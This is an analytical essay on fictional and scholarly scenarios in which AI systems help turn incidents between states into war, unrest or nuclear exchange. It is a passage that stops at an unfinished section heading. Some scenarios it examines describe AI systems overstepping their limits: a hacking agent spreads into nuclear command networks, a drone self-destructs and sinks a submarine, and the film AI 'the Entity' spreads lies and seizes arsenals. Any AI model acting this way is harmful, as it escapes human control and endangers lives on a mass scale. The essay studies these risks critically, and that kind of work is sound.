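# AI-driven escalation between states: what the scenarios say about war, unrest and financial collapse, and how far to believe them

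## What is an AI escalation scenario?

An AI escalation scenario is an invented but reasoned sequence of events in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help turn an incident between states into a disaster. The political scientist James Johnson (2024) gives an example in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*. At 06:30 one morning in 2030, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. China and the United States each have software that tracks the other side's movements and recommends a response. Each program classes the other side's moves as a threat, leaders on both sides take the advice, and by 07:55 the American program is recommending a limited nuclear strike. Investigators in the scenario later take comfort that nobody used a fully autonomous weapon.

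The disaster is usually a war, though in some scenarios it comes about through false information, riots or a market collapse. "Reasoned" in the definition means that the writer intends each step to follow from the one before, so a reader can stop at any step and ask whether real officers, software or governments would behave that way. A scenario is therefore a kind of argument, and a reader can learn from the step where it fails without believing that any of it will happen.

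### Ladders and slopes

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, either step by step or in a single jump. An action counts as escalation if it crosses a threshold that at least one side regards as significant, and the two sides may draw their thresholds in different places. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the missiles as a major escalation.

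Escalation is usually pictured as a ladder. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist, drew one with 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). He had worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to the US Air Force. The bottom rungs are diplomatic gestures, and the first nuclear weapon goes off at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War". According to an article in the magazine Prospect, the historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons from that rung on. Kahn wanted to show that even a nuclear war might proceed in steps, with a decision at each rung and some chance of coming back down. He also called the ladder a "scenario generator", and later writers have used it to generate scenarios.

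Kahn's ladder suits deliberate escalation. He thought that annihilation was unlikely to come by accident and that nations might escalate to it by choice. Most AI scenarios reflect the opposite worry, that nations could end up there without choosing to. An image from Kahn's former colleague Thomas Schelling fits these scenarios better. Two adversaries are roped together on a curved slope that steepens towards a chasm, and neither knows how much the next step adds to the risk of slipping.

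Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In deliberate escalation, a government knows that it is crossing a line and thinks it worthwhile, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately but does not see that the other side will take the act as crossing a line. When UN forces pushed north through Korea in 1950, Washington discounted the chance that China would intervene, but it did. Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped to bring on the Blitz. Threats can deter only deliberate escalation. Preventing the inadvertent kind requires making the other side's lines clear to a government, and preventing malfunctions requires engineering.

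According to a 2024 commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, truly inadvertent wars are rare, in the sense that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which war starts without either government choosing it. It is a much weaker objection to scenarios in which both governments misread each other but authorise every order, as Beijing authorised its entry into the Korean War.

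### Warnings, advice and weapons

Many of these scenarios end in nuclear use, so they depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) explains that NC3 must make authorised use possible while preventing any unauthorised or accidental launch. In the United States, only the President can authorise nuclear use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021); advisers may offer advice but must then transmit the order. A later *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 contains 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, so nobody could hand it all to an AI at once. "AI in NC3" can therefore mean anything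 from software that sorts satellite images to software that proposes a strike, and a scenario is much easier to judge when its writer specifies which.

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Its appeal is that missiles in known silos may not survive the wait. The danger is that the report may be false, and there is very little time to find out. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the traditional decision window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and argues that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, cut it to under ten. Scenario writers often use this time pressure because a false alarm that a government could sort out in a day becomes a believable cause of war when the government has ten minutes.

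The scenarios involve two main kinds of military AI. A decision-support system analyses a situation and recommends actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Johnson's 2030 collision scenario centres on decision support, while another scenario in the same article centres on drones that attack an American carrier while out of contact with their controllers. The difference matters for blame and for remedies, because in the collision scenario a person could always have rejected the system's recommendations.

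Officials usually describe the human's position in terms of a loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) uses the US Defense Department's wording from 2012, under which a human is *in* the loop when a weapon cannot engage until an operator has selected and authorised the target. A human *on* the loop can stop the weapon, but it can engage without their approval. With the human *out* of the loop, the system runs by itself. These definitions work tolerably well for a gun or a missile battery, but they are harder to apply to earlier steps in the chain of decisions. In May 2026 the United States restated that it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions, but states have agreed no definition of what that requires. It is unclear, for example, whether a warning officer who reads an AI's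 summary of the radar data and passes it on counts as a human in the loop.

A human overseeing an AI system may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide it into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on bad advice. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Earlier research cited in the paper found more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

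The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice even when the machine is the better judge. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had identified it correctly. In their own experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias on an imaginary target-identification task than members of the public of similar age and education. A survey taken for course credit is very different from a missile warning, but the result suggests that deference varies with the person and perhaps with the training, so a scenario writer who has an officer defer to a machine needs to explain why.

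### Four kinds of scenario

People write these scenarios for quite different purposes, and the purpose decides which steps get in.

**Entertainment** has to hold an audience, so the writer picks whatever step raises the tension and tends to give the machine a voice and a motive. The writer can also stretch time. The nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite* (2025) spends 112 minutes on 18 minutes of deliberation, by AI Frontiers' count. These choices are fine in a film but become a problem when somebody mistakes the film for analysis. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, Cole and Singer recall that the CIA invited Hollywood writers to advise it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and got new movie plots, with little insight into how terrorists actually work.

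An **advocacy film** uses the same techniques to support a policy demand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Artificial Escalation'* presents a short film made for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, along with a list of hazards and a call for hard limits on AI in nuclear command. The writer of such a film will naturally choose steps that show those hazards, and has little reason to include an officer who double-checks and finds the error.

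**Useful fiction** is written for military officers and officials. August Cole, a former defence reporter, and P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, define it as "a deliberate fusion of narrative's power with real-world research's utility". They also call it FICINT, for "fictional intelligence", by analogy with HUMINT and SIGINT, the intelligence that agencies collect from people and from signals. Under their rules, the story is set in the real world, its characters behave realistically, and plans go wrong as they do in war. They rule out "vaporware", so every technology must already exist or be in development. The writer stays within a generation or two of the present and does the research that a non-fiction book would need. A step can be included if a source supports it, and the sources are printed in notes.

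Some scenarios are written as stories, partly because a character can lead a reader through unfamiliar technology, and partly because officials read novels to the end. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission feared that its 182-page report would go unread, so it opened the report with a short story about a congressional staffer in the aftermath of cyberattacks on Washington. Cole and Singer compare the method to blending spinach into a child's fruit smoothie, and they openly want to move readers to act as well as inform them. Their claims about prediction have varied. When Defense One (2026), a US defence news site, launched a "Fictional Intelligence" series, Singer called the stories "not predictions, but tools", while the earlier article had said that useful fiction can sometimes be "an act of prediction". According to a piece in The Story, ambiguity is common in literary fiction but largely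 absent from useful fiction, because it is of little help to somebody trying to deploy a new fleet of submarines. An officer who reads such a story therefore gets one clear, well-annotated course of events and has to work out the alternatives alone.

The scholarly **future counterfactual** is meant to deal with those other paths. The political scientist Steven Weber proposed the idea in 1996 as "counterfactual history of the future". An ordinary counterfactual changes one past event (suppose the Archduke had survived Sarajevo) and reasons forward. Weber argued that the reasoning has the same form when the event lies in the future. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, builds a procedure on this idea. The scenario writer first states the assumptions, for instance that two nuclear-armed states are already in a crisis, and then describes a triggering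 event, the mechanisms that lead on from it, and an outcome. The writer also separates what is fairly certain from what is not, says what evidence would count against the story, and keeps the causal chain short.

Johnson keeps the chain of events short because every extra link gives some other event a chance to intervene and change the outcome. If each step were 80 per cent likely once the previous one had happened (an invented figure), a chain of three steps would run to its end about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a chain of ten about one time in ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). These are the chances of one particular path, and other paths might lead to the same war. Johnson attaches no real probabilities to the scenarios because the data on nuclear war are too thin to support any.

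The procedure is useful for questioning assumptions. The 2030 collision scenario challenges the belief that nuclear stalemate keeps smaller fights between nuclear powers from escalating past a safe limit. One coherent account of how such a fight could pass that limit is enough to cast doubt on the belief, but it cannot show that this is likely to happen. Johnson concedes in the 2024 article that fictional scenarios rely on hypotheses nobody can falsify, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 article's requirement that a good scenario be falsifiable.

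### From the hostile machine to the stumble

AI escalation scenarios appeared in film as early as *The Invisible Boy* (1957), which AI Frontiers considers arguably the first film to combine AI with nuclear weapons. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *The Terminator* (1984) popularised the story of a defence computer that controls the missiles and develops aims that humanity stands in the way of. The computer in *WarGames* (1983), released a year before *The Terminator*, has no malice but cannot tell a game from a war. This kind of story did not replace the one about a hostile machine, which appeared most recently in the *Mission: Impossible* films.

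AI escalation scenarios also draw on a tradition among strategists and soldiers. Herman Kahn, who loved science fiction as a child, used invented scenarios as a working method, although critics objected that nobody could know such things. During the Cold War, NATO officers read Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War* and Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, novels about the battles they might have to fight. Cole and Singer's *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between the United States and China, added research endnotes to that tradition. Armed forces have commissioned similar work under the label "useful fiction", including a British Army story about land warfare 20 years ahead and a series of US Army graphic novellas on cyberwarfare.

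In most of the newer scenarios, the AI isn't trying to harm anyone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article notes that stories of lost control usually feature a rogue AI or a malicious user, but argues that the most realistic possibility is that people willingly give up control while believing they still have it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise locates the danger in the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without needing an AI that decides to start a conflict. To judge such scenarios, a sceptic has to ask about deadlines, sensors, procedures and officers' habits, which people can observe or at least rehearse, rather than whether an AI could develop hostile aims.

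A commentary in AI Frontiers goes further than most scenarios in treating escalation as something states stumble into. It argues that no leader, elected or authoritarian, would let a machine make a launch decision or follow its advice against their own judgment. The real risks, it argues, are an arms race that leaves every side feeling less secure, misperception, and fast new weapons that leave less time to think. On that view, even Johnson's two advisory programs have more influence than any government would give them.

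## How does a small incident become a war in these stories?

One way to judge how much influence the software has in an escalation scenario is to count who takes each step. A step is anything that changes what one side does to the other or how ready it is to fight. A machine may act alone, a person (including a president) may approve what a system recommended, or a leader or commander may decide on something no system had proposed. The count excludes the accident or attack that opens the story and any warnings that only inform people. Someone else could divide the steps more finely and get different totals, so the order in which machines and people act is more informative than the totals.

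### From a stray drone to nuclear war

*Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 film by the Future of Life Institute, has the most detailed timetable. The institute published a backstory for the film with clock times, some to the second, and notes on the research behind the steps. The story is set in 2032. The United States has added a decision-support system called TLDR to the network that connects its forces' sensors and weapons, and China has a similar system called TLDR-China.

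In the story, governments have also made choices that have little to do with AI. China has given up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, under which it kept warheads apart from their missiles, and has adopted launch on warning. The United States has supplied Taiwan with cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and has not let anyone inspect them. The ending depends on these choices, and the writers call both governments unwise when introducing them.

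At 2:18 a.m. Mountain Time, a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace. The rest follows in 22 steps.

| Time | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2:22 | Taiwan shoots the drone down, an option TLDR offered | Person approves advice |
| by 2:26 | China launches a "limited" test of a cyberweapon against Taiwan | Person approves advice |
| 2:26 | The cyberweapon spreads into American NC3 | Machine alone |
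| 2:27 | An operator at NORAD, the North American warning command, accepts a heightened alert | Person approves advice |
| 2:28:13 | A Chinese monitoring system raises its own alert level | Machine alone |
| seconds later | TLDR readies American and Taiwanese missile defences | Machine alone |
| seconds later | China's system orders its missiles to harden or move | Machine alone |
| 2:28:37 | Chinese protective software sends out false data | Machine alone |
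| about 2:29 | Taiwan's missile-defence system raises the island's alert level | Machine alone |
| about 2:29 | The United States turns on "automatic cyberdefenses" that also attack | Person approves advice |
| 2:32 | The United States goes to DEFCON 2, one level below maximum readiness | Person approves advice |
| by 2:41 | China begins a cyberoffensive against Taiwan | Person approves advice |
| by 2:41 | Chinese underwater drones close in on American submarines | Person approves advice |
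| by 2:41 | The United States warns its submarines, and many change course | Leader or commander decides |
| 2:42 | The submarine USS *Nebraska* fires a decoy torpedo at a drone | Leader or commander decides |
| 2:43 | The drone blows itself up and sinks the *Nebraska* | Machine alone |
| by 3:15 | The US President approves sabotage of Chinese missiles | Leader or commander decides |
| 3:00–3:30 | Taiwan loosens its rules of engagement and shoots down more drones | Leader or commander decides |
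| 3:00–3:30 | Chinese aircraft fire on Taiwan's coastal air defences | Leader or commander decides |
| 3:32 | Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles at the mainland | Leader or commander decides |
| 3:51 | China launches 376 nuclear warheads | Leader or commander decides |
| 3:55 | The United States launches 699 | Leader or commander decides |

Machines act alone in seven steps, people approve advice from machines in seven, and leaders or commanders decide in eight. The backstory does not identify who orders the final launches, but nothing in it gives software the authority to launch.

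At 2:18, nobody wants a war. Chinese commanders notice that the drone is off course and try to tell Taiwanese or American forces, but they can't get through in four minutes. One of the backstory's notes cites research suggesting that military strategists are less forgiving of the other side's mistake when an AI made it than when a human did. If that is right, a stray drone is more dangerous than a lost pilot would be.

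The local quarrel becomes a nuclear one when China uses a cyberweapon. China's commanders think the shootdown calls for some response, and they have been looking for an excuse to test an AI hacking agent. They had added the test to TLDR-China's priorities, so the system proposes it over an option that would otherwise have ranked first, and they approve. The agent's designers discouraged it from entering NC3 but did not block it. China doesn't know that Taiwan's network connects to the American one. It also doesn't know that the American network connects to NC3, because Washington has publicly denied that link. The agent gets in through a carefully crafted fax to a machine in Nebraska. In the terms used earlier, the test is deliberate and the intrusion is accidental, but Washington treats an attack on NC3 as crossing a nuclear red line.

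A Chinese system that monitors American NC3 then detects the heightened alert and raises its own. An American system that monitors Chinese NC3 detects that change, and TLDR readies the missile defences, which it may do without approval because this counts as only a change in alert level. Human experts gave China's software a rule that the United States would ready its missile defences early in a first strike, but American planners intend to do so late, to avoid alarming China. The Chinese system orders the missiles to safety, and the procedure for protecting them includes releasing false data to confuse the other side's software, a step that nobody chose. TLDR's inputs now contradict one another in ways that never occurred in its training. Its designers set it to over-react whenever no lives are directly at stake, because they reasoned that an operator could always overrule it.

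This run lasts 24 seconds and is the only part of the escalation that is plainly too fast for people to follow. The institute's page for the film describes commanders who find that "everything has sped up" and have little time to work out what is happening. But in the backstory's timetable, 82 minutes pass between the end of the run and China's launch, long enough for the National Security Council in Washington to hold a furious debate. The steps in the table also change at about 2:41. The first 13 are all either a machine acting alone or a person approving advice, while eight of the last nine are decisions that no system proposed. The software brings both countries to high alert, and people then take them to war. Those people are relying on broken communications and data the software has corrupted, so the software is still partly responsible. But slowing the machines down would not by itself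 remove the decisions that kill people.

The loss of the submarine shows how a safeguard can fail. Drone A231 may not attack an American missile submarine without a specific coded order, and it never receives one. But it is also programmed to avoid capture, by destroying itself if necessary. It is good at following submarines at a distance, but its new orders bring it close to a manoeuvring target, which is far outside its training. When the decoy torpedo approaches, the drone self-destructs beside the hull and sinks the submarine. Chinese commanders don't know they have sunk it, because the drones report only occasionally. The Americans know the submarine is gone but not that it was an accident. A hotline would have helped only if the Americans had used it to ask what had happened, because the Chinese didn't know there was anything to explain.

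The American reply is meant to be measured. Cyber Command proposes to disable some of China's newer land-based weapons without killing anybody, and it keeps 176 warheads from being launched. To Beijing, this looks like the start of an attempt to disarm it. Soon afterwards, Chinese radar picks up 34 cruise missiles from Taiwan. They carry conventional warheads, but China cannot tell. The missiles need 30 to 90 minutes to reach their targets. China launches its nuclear missiles after 19 minutes, before the first cruise missile could have landed and shown what it carried. A total of 1,023 warheads reach their targets in the two countries.

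### Two advisers and a collision at sea

*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an earlier and much shorter story by three American officers, also describes a war between advisory systems, the American EARS (Enhanced Autonomous Recommendation System) and the Chinese AMAS (Advanced Military Advisory System). Neither may authorise lethal force, but China has connected AMAS directly to its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems, which automatically raise their readiness when AMAS calls for it.

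At 04:35 a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship on its way to an artificial island, and the Chinese ship sinks with a secret weapons package on board. Three unrelated events happen around the same time. Online interest in a protest against the Chinese government passes ten million hits, a threshold Beijing had set in advance. Vietnamese troops are preparing for an exercise near the Chinese border. An American carrier group enters the South China Sea ten minutes after the collision. A human analyst might have recognised some of this as coincidence.

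By 04:47 EARS has warned American commanders of cyber intrusions, Chinese logistics systems starting up, satellites manoeuvring, and a surge of power at railgun sites. By 05:00 the Pacific headquarters, the Pentagon and the White House are deliberating. At 05:05 AMAS warns Chinese leaders that communications between the Pacific and Washington have increased. The story doesn't make the connection explicit, but the extra traffic presumably comes from these deliberations, so AMAS is presenting American caution to Chinese leaders as a sign of attack.

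At 05:15 American leaders accept EARS's advice and order a show of force. AMAS classifies this as preparation for a strike and recommends hitting American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases first. Chinese leaders agree at 05:20. Seven seconds later EARS warns that hypersonic missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds, and it recommends a limited nuclear strike. It forecasts that China will retaliate in kind but spare the American homeland. The forecast is correct, and by 06:24 the exchange is over and millions are dead.

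Johnson's 2024 collision scenario follows almost the same sequence as the officers' story. The American program is SPRS (Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System), and the Chinese one is SIAS (Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System). A wave of bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations follows the 06:30 collision. By 07:15 there are also cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and automated Chinese logistics, and China's mobile nuclear launchers are moving suspiciously, a detail absent from the officers' story. SPRS recommends a show of force at 07:20, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait at 07:25. SIAS reports heavier American communications at 07:35 and recommends a limited pre-emptive strike at 07:45. Chinese leaders approve it at 07:50, and SPRS recommends a nuclear response at 07:55.

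The count is the same for both plots. Machines act alone once, in China's automatic preparations. People approve advice three times, for the show of force, the Chinese strike and the American nuclear strike. Leaders decide without any recorded advice once, when China replies with nuclear weapons. (Johnson doesn't specify who directs the bots and deepfakes, so they are left out.)

Both plots depend on haste, although for most of the time no missiles are in flight. In *The Machine Beneath*, Chinese leaders approve a first strike five minutes after the American show of force because AMAS has led them to believe that an attack could begin at any moment. In Johnson's version, each government also takes five minutes to accept its system's recommendation. Under launch on warning, missiles in flight set the deadline, but in these stories the deadline is an estimate by the same program that recommends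 the attack. Sceptics have the most reason to doubt this step, because a Chinese government that waited an hour would have found that no American attack was coming.

These two stories are by different writers, but they reach the same ending by such similar steps that together they provide little more evidence than one would, whatever the reason for the likeness. In each, a collision sinks a Chinese vessel. An American program treats automated logistics and moving satellites as a threat, and a Chinese program treats busy American communications as one. The Chinese program then recommends a limited pre-emptive strike, and the American program recommends a limited nuclear strike.

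Repeated publication doesn't add to the evidence either. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, set the collision scenario in 2025. The 2024 version moves it to 2030 and changes the Taiwanese president, but keeps every clock time. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, describes the book as opening with the same flash war. These are retellings of one story, though a reader who finds it in all these places may think that experts keep arriving at it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or escalating a war.

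### A swarm out of contact

Johnson's other 2024 scenario begins with China already invading Taiwan, rather than with a small incident. After stealth fighters and a swarm of semi-autonomous drones, the "Little Dragons", wreck the island's air defences, a group of underwater vehicles sends the swarm a distress signal about an approaching American carrier group. The drones are low on power and too far away to contact their controllers, so they have to decide for themselves whether to attack.

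The crew of a carrier patrolling the South China Sea detect aggressive movements by Chinese torpedo drones. They release decoys and then try to destroy the swarm, which attacks in waves and disables the carrier. The Pentagon sends a B-21 bomber and its accompanying drones to attack Yulin Naval Base on the Chinese island of Hainan. An AI co-pilot works from a list of approved targets and chooses the weapons and timing.

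Yulin is also the home of China's nuclear missile submarines. In an earlier version, which Johnson published with the European Leadership Network in 2023, the strike is meant to degrade Chinese command and control without destroying it, but Beijing takes it as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Although each government thinks it is acting proportionately, China ends up striking American bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and setting off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii to disable electronics and signal resolve.

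Machines act alone three times here: the underwater vehicles raise the alarm, the swarm attacks, and the co-pilot directs the bomber's escorts. People make the decision at four other steps, without simply approving a system's recommendation: the carrier opens fire, the Pentagon sends the bomber, and China orders two separate strikes.

| Scenario | Machine alone | Person approves advice | Leader or commander decides |
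|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Escalation* | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| *The Machine Beneath* | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Johnson, collision | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Johnson, drone swarm | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In all four stories, the AI causes harm before any nuclear launch, either by changing what leaders believe about the other side or by starting a fight they feel obliged to respond to. No machine launches a nuclear weapon by itself.

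### The plot they share

The stories share a common plot. Something ambiguous happens, usually at sea or in the air near Taiwan. One side's automatic systems make preparations, which the other side takes as evidence of intent. The other side then makes its own preparations, setting off more alerts on the first side. Leaders receive the systems' advice under time pressure and accept it, and nobody gets through on a hotline. Afterwards, no one can reconstruct why the systems recommended what they did.

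Not every story fits this pattern completely. The two collision plots contain all of it, if leaders who never try to call count as lacking a hotline. *Artificial Escalation* ends in nuclear winter and famine, without an inquiry. In the drone scenario, leaders don't wait for a system's advice, and the trouble starts because the drones cannot contact their controllers.

Every part of the plot helps cause the war except the inquiry, which comes at the end. In *The Machine Beneath*, the designers explain that their military and business customers left no time for the constant updating that a record of the systems' reasoning would have needed. Johnson's investigators find no usable logs, because of time limits, encryption and privacy rules. These endings affect what happens next. In the officers' story, both governments retire their systems, yet almost every country ends up with something similar.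 The same opacity also matters during the crisis, because a leader with five minutes cannot question a system's advice when even its designers cannot explain the basis for it.

*Artificial Escalation* blames the missing hotline on an almost total lack of trust and a failure to set up channels in advance. In reality, China and the United States have several channels. War on the Rocks lists a secure telephone link between their presidents and a defence telephone link agreed in 2008, which gained video in 2015. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report, Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to reopen it, but they have made little use of it.

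Relations between the United States and China improved in 2026. In July a Pentagon official described communication between the two militaries as "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A new working group on crisis communication first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two governments have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), though it has no means of enforcement.

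So a scenario is now more believable if somebody doesn't answer the hotline than if there is no hotline. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* notes that China has repeatedly left its hotline with the Philippines unused, even when a call might have reduced the risk of escalation. But Washington did use its Cold War hotline to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A call between capitals would probably come too late for a drone with four minutes left to fly, but leaders could easily use one to explain a cruise missile that takes half an hour or more to arrive, provided the other side believed them.

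### Which steps the war depends on

The opening incident is one of the easiest steps to replace. EARS's warning at 04:47 doesn't mention the collision, and in a tense enough year another mishap would have the same effect. Finding the steps that matter means removing each in turn and checking whether the later ones still have a cause.

Automatic preparations matter a great deal in the collision plots. If Chinese logistics, satellites and power stations had needed a person's approval to change their readiness, EARS would have had much less to report, and American leaders might never have ordered a show of force. Requiring approval would also have interrupted the 24-second run in *Artificial Escalation*. Militaries are unlikely to welcome such a rule, because fast preparation is one reason they want these systems, and a change of alert level seems harmless as long as no weapon fires.

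Price and colleagues think the war in their scenario would probably not have turned nuclear if each system had recommended contacting the adversary as the crisis developed. That is convincing for 04:47 or 05:05, but much less so once missiles are 73 seconds from impact. They also suggest protocols that delay each round of escalation, and international rules barring such systems from recommending a strategic attack. Such a ban would remove the advice behind both the Chinese first strike and the American nuclear strike. The systems could still recommend the show of force, but they could no longer follow it with a ready-made plan of attack.

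Johnson prefers to separate nuclear weapons and their command systems from everything else, and argues that this would probably rule out the kind of system in the collision scenario. Separation would address the nuclear recommendation at 07:55 but do less to prevent the Chinese conventional strike five minutes earlier, so the two countries would still be at war. It would help more in *Artificial Escalation*, where the cyberweapon could not have spread into NC3 at 2:26 and the operator at NORAD would have had no intrusion to react to.

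A refusal by any leader would also stop the collision plots, which need three approvals in a row. Johnson mentions in a note that commanders might instead delay and avert the disaster. *Artificial Escalation* depends less on any single decision, because its warnings come from several sources. If an American officer had rejected DEFCON 2, Beijing would still have seen cyberattacks from the United States and Taiwan and a change in their missile defences, and would probably still have sent its drones closer to the submarines.

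The last half hour of that story hardly depends on AI. A war over Taiwan that began for entirely human reasons could reach the situation the story describes at 3:32 and end the same way. If China had kept its warheads apart from its missiles, it could not have launched hundreds of them 19 minutes after a warning. Inspections might have assured Beijing that Taiwan's cruise missiles were conventional.

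In the drone scenario, the obvious remedy is to forbid a swarm from attacking when it has lost contact with its controllers. Johnson acknowledges that a person could make the final decision instead, but expects the tactical advantages of autonomy to outweigh ethical objections. The Pentagon could also have chosen a target other than a nuclear submarine base, and Beijing would then have had no reason to think its deterrent was under attack. Neither the ban nor a different target would have stopped the invasion of Taiwan.

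## How do the stories connect disinformation and unrest to war?

False information and unrest play only a small part in the collision stories. Johnson's plot includes bots and deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), and *The Machine Beneath* includes online protest. Other writers make false information the main cause and describe four ways it can lead to war. Public anger can limit leaders' choices, or a government can blame an enemy for unrest. Commanders can respond to fabricated evidence of an attack, or software that scans social media can treat the uproar as a warning sign.

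These plots assume that false content spreads, that people believe it, and that their belief leads to riots or war. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. A story that cuts from millions of people watching a fake video to a burning embassy skips the hardest part, which is showing that viewers believed the video and that their belief led to the attack.

### A false attack on a real base

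The graphic novel *Invisible Force*, which the ASU Threatcasting Lab (2020) at Arizona State University produced with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes the steps in detail. In 2030, refugees from drought and war crowd the border of Atropia, an invented country, and UN troops arrive to help contain an epidemic. Neighbouring Donovia tries to destabilise the region by spreading false reports that American and French soldiers have raided an ancient shrine and that doctors are injecting babies with Ebola. On 5 July, videos circulate of a market bombing and people hear that 28 schoolgirls have been kidnapped. Neither event happened, but even footage of the girls returning from a field trip fails to convince the public that they are safe.

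Renny Gleeson, an advertising executive who wrote one of the book's commentaries, calls such material "storyweapons", meaning hostile narratives spread through networks to "hijack decision-making". Gleeson argues that a storyweapon only has to be true enough to fit what its audience already feels. In the plot, for example, Donovian hackers spoil vaccine doses by warming the delivery vans at night, when nobody will notice. Doctors then inject children with the bad vaccine, which gives the rumour some truth even though they aren't poisoning anyone.

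The shooting starts on 9 July, after a cyberattack at 3:02 p.m. cuts most of the UN base's outgoing communications. By 3:06 public reports show the base under attack, and headquarters, unable to check, sends a reaction force. The soldiers arrive at 3:21 expecting a battle, and violence breaks out. Bots spread footage of the shooting while refugees hear that the troops have come to drive them from the camp. After a rocket attack at 3:25, a crowd storms the gates and separatists capture an American sergeant. AI-generated hostage videos then appear, with a new one each time analysts debunk the last, and commanders argue over whether to retaliate.

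This is a believable way for fabricated evidence to reach commanders, because the deception has to last only 15 minutes. But it lasts that long because of the cyberattack. If the base commander had kept one working line to headquarters, a single call could have stopped the reaction force, however good the fakes were. The plot also stops well short of a war between states. Any retaliation would presumably fall on the separatists, and the book leaves open whether governments would treat Donovia's part as an act of war.

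### The Entity and the blackout

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a hostile AI called the Entity fills the world's screens with lies. According to WBUR's review (2025), the lies are designed to make people hate each other, and they send nations to war over "phony intel". Fandom's plot summary adds panic, civil unrest, martial law and a cult that expects the Entity to rebuild civilisation. The nuclear crisis, however, arises because the Entity takes over one country's arsenal after another, and the American president receives a list of foreign targets to destroy in order to cripple those arsenals, as GamesRadar+ recounts. The president refuses. The cult affects the plot because its members infiltrate the armed forces, but nearly all the false news could be cut without changing the president's scene in the bunker.

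*A (Possible) Two-Prongued Kill Chain* (Schwab, 2026) is much more modest. Josephine Schwab imagines an attacker who disrupts a medium-sized democracy's power grid and floods the country with AI-made disinformation at a moment of political strain. Schwab calls this a stress test, rates the likelihood of a perfectly synchronised attack in any one year as reasonably low, and argues only that the parts already exist. AI can help map weak points in infrastructure, people running networks of fake accounts are experimenting with generative AI, and outsiders have exploited events such as the Spanish floods and the 2024 elections in the United States and Taiwan.

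A blackout combined with disinformation is worse than either alone, because the blackout removes some of the ways people check rumours, much as the severed network does in *Invisible Force*. But Schwab is testing whether institutions would fail. To turn the scenario into a war, a writer would have to add a government that blames a particular foreign state for the blackout and retaliates, and explain why that government is so sure.

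Anger has a larger role in *The Post-Truth Information Environment, Artificial Intelligence, and International Security* (Geipel, 2025). Gary Geipel, who teaches defence studies at Missouri State University, expects governments and armed groups to use AI for "rage farming", which means using a chosen audience's media feeds to inflame it against a person or country. Geipel thinks this will trigger, prolong and intensify conflicts. In another of Geipel's scenarios, however, people absorbed in virtual worlds might care so little about foreign affairs that even authoritarian governments would struggle to interest them in a war.

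### India and Pakistan, May 2025

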